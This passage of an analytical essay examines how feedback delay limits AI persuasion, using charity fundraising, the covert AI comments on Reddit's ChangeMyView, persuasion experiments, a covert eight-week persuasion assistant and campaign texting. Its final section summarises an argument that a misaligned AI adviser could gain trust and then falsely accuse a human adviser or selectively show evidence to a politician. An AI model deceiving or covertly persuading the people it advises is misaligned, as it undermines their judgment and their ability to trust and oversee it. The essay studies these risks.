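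One partial solution is to release the policy at normal speed but keep a random 5% of donors on the old one for a year. With 5,000 donors in that group, the charity could detect a fall in renewals from 30% to about 28%, though only after it had happened. This works best if the policy stays fixed. If the charity keeps updating the policy all year, the comparison covers every version together, and the charity can't tell which update caused the fall.

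The charity could also match the wait to the size of the change. New wording for a familiar request might need only a few days. A new tactic, such as invented deadlines or appeals to guilt, should wait at least until gifts come in, because its harms are more likely to appear late. This rule is hard to apply because reinforcement learning doesn't separate new tactics from new wording, and a shift towards guilt may happen through many small changes of wording.

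### Consent

When a system learns from live interactions, everyone it reaches becomes part of an experiment. Song and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee, and visitors could ask the researchers to remove them from the video recordings. A donor who opens a letter has agreed to much less than someone who signs up for a paid study to chat with an AI system.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Reddit's ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments over several months. Some accounts invented personal histories, and one claimed to be a rape survivor. For some comments, the researchers had a language model guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. The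 forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable, but after protests they decided not to publish it.

The forum attracts this kind of research because it solves much of the feedback problem. People argue there by choice, and a user whose view has changed awards the commenter a "delta", often within hours or days. The secrecy also made the test realistic, since people may argue differently with a machine they know is studying them.

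Asking for consent needn't slow the feedback loop much. A charity could ask its donors once whether an AI system may write to them and learn from their replies, and then run as many rounds as it likes. But it would have fewer participants, and they would be less representative. Donors who agree are probably friendlier than those who refuse, so a policy that learned from them might misjudge the rest of the list. The charity would then have to choose between learning only from donors who consent and learning from more donors without asking, which might lose their trust if they found out.

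### Personal agents

Personal AI agents could ease the shortage of data on outcomes that take a long time to appear, because they stay with the same person for months. An agent with access to someone's email might see a year later whether a supplier kept to a deal the agent had negotiated. OpenAI launched agents of this kind, called dots, on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on". Meta had launched its own agent, Muse, three weeks earlier.

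The companies collect some of the data such training would need. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, while business customers are opted out by default. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, so quick ratings can be used for training even when the rest of a user's data isn't. Browsing data is harder to obtain because a separate setting controls training on the pages people visit in OpenAI's browser, and it is off by default, according to *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*.

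Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the company can use Muse queries unless users turn this off. Muse carries no advertising, but Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If it succeeds, purchases would be a tempting reward because they are quick to observe and earn the company money.

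None of these documents mentions rewarding a model for how things turn out for the user months later, so it is unknown whether either company does this. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work. The dot may do this by storing notes, without any change to the model's weights, in which case what it learns about its user would not reach other users' dots.

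The opt-out is also available only to the account holder. When a dot writes to a landlord on a tenant's behalf, the landlord's replies become part of the record and he cannot opt out, even though a system would need his reactions to learn to negotiate.

Even a company that wanted to train on long-run outcomes would have to wait for them. As of early December 2026, both agents had been publicly available for less than three months, so the first year-long outcomes can't be observed before September 2027.

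## Whether skill from short loops works in the field

AI systems can already out-persuade expert humans in text conversations without having trained on votes or renewals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. The table shows how much further their opinions moved than those of a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

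| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
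| AI models | A prompt | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the best of them could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

AI's lead was larger in fundraising. For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence. But people give away part of a small windfall more easily than their own money, and the canvassers probably had more practice at talking than at typing.

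### What the models had learned

The researchers used commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and describe no extra training for persuasion. They prompted each model to argue by providing information. The models' skill therefore came from pretraining text and their developers' general training.

Feedback from people did shape the prompts. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had compared several strategies and found that giving information changed opinions most. Another earlier study suggested the approach for the donation experiment, explaining what a gift achieves. In both cases, researchers learned from the results and put the lesson in a prompt. This amounts to roughly one round of learning per task, and for opinions the outcome came minutes after each conversation.

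The canvassers had far more practice with real people than the models did. Those in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a canvasser usually finds out on the spot whether someone will give. The models still outperformed them, so an AI system doesn't need long experience with people to win a single text conversation, and feedback delay can't be what limits it there.

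### An advantage in speed

Much of the AI's lead came from how fast it writes. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models' messages to about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

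The slowed-down models also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims explained 75%. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation and were as persuasive as the slowed-down models. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

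Coaching gave the debaters quick feedback of the kind a learning system would get. They saw how much each past conversation had changed the other person's views, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

At human speed, the models were about as good as coached champions, which is impressive for systems with no special training. Their extra advantage came from fitting more argument into the same 14 minutes, which requires someone willing to read it. At 294 words a message and six or seven messages, a participant read about 1,900 words, which a donor who skims a letter won't do.

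Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, the researchers followed up with participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and those who had talked to the AI gave no more than anyone else. This result is discouraging for a charity that depends on renewals, although nobody had spoken to these people again before asking for the second gift.

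### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Participants in such experiments agree to a long conversation on a topic someone else chose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who mostly chose their own topics. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

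After a four-week introduction, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had an assistant that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject once per conversation, in a sentence or two, if there was a natural opening. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

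The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to support shifting by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the small covert effect is that basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and some suggested topics, but the assistant still never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group.

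| People measured | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone with the covert assistant | 0.034 |
| Those who received its argument at least once | 0.068 |
| Those who received it, among people with an opening for it in the day before the survey | 0.14 |
| Everyone assigned the open conversation | 0.36 |

People who received the argument moved less than a fifth as far as people in the open conversation, so rarity was not the only problem. Some of the difference may be because the effect faded, since it was larger when there had been an opening within the last day. But people created those openings by what they chose to talk about, so those with recent openings may have differed from the rest in other ways. The covert assistant also wrote less about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

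Repeated persuasion didn't noticeably increase the effect. The researchers used participants' conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the two groups' opinions moved by about the same amount. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up.

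Velez and colleagues delivered the persuasion entirely through the assistant's instructions and did not train the model. They refined those instructions over two days by replaying the opening messages of real conversations and scoring how often, how evenly and how naturally the assistant raised basic income. They did not score whether anyone changed their mind. With the final version, the assistant raised basic income in 23% to 30% of the test conversations, far more often than in live use. The tasks participants had during the first four weeks, which included researching economic data, may explain part of the gap.

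The covert group was more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were small, around 0.12 standard deviations. The covert group used the assistant about as much as the control group did, but the researchers were paying participants to hold ten conversations a week.

### Texts that few people answer

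American political campaigns tried conversational AI on voters who hadn't signed up for a study. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of text conversations a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to persuade them.

Few voters respond to campaign outreach. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that got a response from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who responded, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. During the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting one candidate sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, responded.

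Fundraising by text has similar reply rates. According to CMOtech, two companies that sell campaign software reported a 2% response rate to nearly 71,000 texts, and nearly 14% of the people who engaged became donors. That is about 200 donors, or 0.28% of the texts, a rate between M+R's email benchmark and the Danish charity's response rate. The companies chose which campaign to publicise, so a typical campaign may do worse.

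None of these campaigns was a controlled test of persuasion. Voters who reply may already agree with the candidate, and some who don't reply may still have read the message. But the figures show how few people enter the kind of conversation in which AI does well.

### Three possible explanations

Persuasion at scale depends on three quantities:

lasting effect across a list = share who engage × immediate effect on them × share of the effect that lasts

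Suppose 1.7% of the people on a list engage, their opinions move by 13 points, and 15% of that change remains months later. The average lasting effect across the list is then 0.03 points. Using an AI instead of canvassers roughly doubles the immediate effect, but the share of people who engage could in principle rise almost sixtyfold, and the share of the change that lasts almost sevenfold. Most of the room for improvement is therefore outside the conversation itself.

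People may not want to give a persuader their attention. Felix Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting people's attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the AI's arguments costs almost nothing, but the campaign saves at most about half because reaching voters is still expensive. Tadepalli similarly argues that experiments are unusually easy settings, where people volunteer their time and trust the AI by default.

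Another possibility is that the models do badly because they lack the relevant training. Nobody in these studies trained a model to keep someone's attention for months, earn their trust or produce a lasting change.

Or any persuader, human or AI, may be able to change only a few minds for long, even with a century of feedback. People forget arguments, hear the other side and go back to what their friends believe.

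| Explanation | What should happen when people do engage | What training on slow outcomes would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is scarce | Effects as large as in paid experiments | Little, unless it also wins attention |
| Models lack the training | Strong immediate effects that mostly fade | Large gains in attention, trust and lasting change |
| Lasting influence has a low ceiling | Strong immediate effects that mostly fade | Little, for any persuader |

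The reply rates and the 3.4% figure fit the attention explanation well. So does the secret experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView, where people had come to have their opinions challenged. Gülen (2025) recounts in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* that the AI-written comments were better than human ones at changing minds. But scarce attention doesn't explain why opinions drift back after a paid conversation. Participants in the expert comparison gave the AI 14 minutes of attention, yet about 85% of its effect had disappeared months later.

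Tadepalli also offers evidence from the November 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it from Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversational persuasion, because an ad can't answer a viewer's objections and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. His other example, OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, found that none of the five operations had gained a real audience. But those operations used older models and mostly failed to reach people, so we can infer little from them about how persuasive a current model would be once it had someone's attention.

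The fading is consistent with both a lack of training and a low ceiling, and current experiments can't separate the two. In Velez and colleagues' pilot study, a temporary prompt made the assistant present social media favourably to people the researchers had asked to discuss it. The shift in their opinions also faded, from 0.17 standard deviations at first to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer detectable.

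Human persuaders have had generations to learn from slow outcomes, yet their effects faded too, and Velez and colleagues note that campaign advertising has small effects even when professionals run it. But human persuaders seldom measure what happens later, which may be why professional fundraisers were so wrong about thank-you calls. A system that tracked long-term outcomes might learn things that professionals never have.

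Some evidence also suggests that the ceiling is not very low. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long personal conversations. In their own follow-up, the AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans after several months, so the better persuader had a slightly larger lasting effect.

### When delay would matter

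How much feedback delay matters depends on which explanation is right. If the main problem is getting a first reply, a campaign can learn within a day or two which opening message drew more answers. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that AI platforms already use what voters tell them to shape later messages. The number of voters would then limit the campaign more than time would. At Wisconsin's reply rate, it would need about 174,000 recipients per version to detect a 10% relative improvement, so even 1.1 million voters would allow it to compare only six versions.

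Keeping people's attention is slower to learn, because the first day's figures may not show whom a message has driven away. Approval ratings might not help either. Velez and colleagues used a model that predicts users' preferences to score covert replies and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on approval could therefore push a system away from open argument, which changed more minds.

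If the models lack training on slow outcomes, delay is a real limit, but perhaps not a severe one. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, more than half of the immediate effect had gone after a month, so a one-month follow-up would reveal a good deal about what lasts. A developer could train a model on one-month results, with nearly twelve rounds in a year, and compare it with a model trained on immediate opinions, which none of the studies here did. If the effects of the model trained on one-month results lasted clearly longer, a lack of training would have been part of the problem. If several rounds made no difference, the low-ceiling explanation would become more likely, though a better training method might still prove it wrong.

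If lasting influence has a low ceiling, shorter delays won't raise it. A persuader could get around the ceiling by talking to people again before each effect wears off, but no one knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The covert experiment showed no such build-up, but its mentions were so brief that the result is weak evidence about repeated long conversations.

### Influence through being useful

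An AI system might also gain influence by giving good advice for a long time rather than by arguing. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that this is the more serious risk from very capable systems with aims of their own. In its example, an AI that does every kind of remote work better than people advises a busy politician. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is undermining the politician.

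The politician has good reason to believe it, because the AI has usually been right. Staff and outside experts rely on AI as well, so their reports seem to confirm the claim. The AI may not need to lie outright if it can choose which evidence to show. Checking everything would protect the politician, but it would take time, and rivals who trusted their AI systems would move faster.

This kind of influence avoids the attention problem, since the politician asks for the advice. It also makes long-term outcomes more important than skill in debate, because a reputation takes months or years to build. But a system could build a reputation without training on trust. Developers already reward models for writing code that works and answering questions correctly, and those rewards arrive quickly. A charity's system that always gave donors accurate answers about their money might raise renewals even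 if nobody had trained it on them.

Learning how to exploit trust would be much slower. A false accusation might take a year to be discovered, and an AI adviser could make only a few before losing its position. The system would get few attempts with any one person, and each would change how that person responded to the next. It would have to rely mostly on what it had already learned about people.

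The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly. The essay argues that adoption is already under way, citing the US defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network. The second is that people are stubborn, but the essay argues that they usually believe sources that have served them well. The third is that the truth will win out. The essay questions this because people often keep false beliefs despite correction, and a rival AI might be unwilling or badly placed to expose the lie.

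The last reply is the least certain. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can test for it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and looking for changes. That should work well for a slogan repeated to millions of users, but a misleading summary that an AI wrote for one politician from private documents would be harder to detect.

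A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objected instead that an AI adviser would have to be superhuman at persuasion or decision-making before it became a much bigger problem than human advisers are. The commenter said that human technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and that politicians listen to them, but wouldn't call them "extremely persuasive". The commenter also thought the danger was better described as a temptation to defer to a competent system than as persuasion.

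The essay's author replied that the AI might not need to be very skilled at persuasion. A human adviser can influence only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. AI systems could advise many decision-makers at once and summarise much of what they read.

The covert experiment is a weak test of this argument. During the four-week introduction, participants' trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Later, those who trusted it moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who didn't by 0.021, a difference that could easily be chance. A month of help with tasks such as planning trips is very different from years of good advice on important decisions. Participants who disliked the assistant could also easily go back to another chatbot, whereas a politician who depended on an unusually capable adviser would find it much harder to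 leave.
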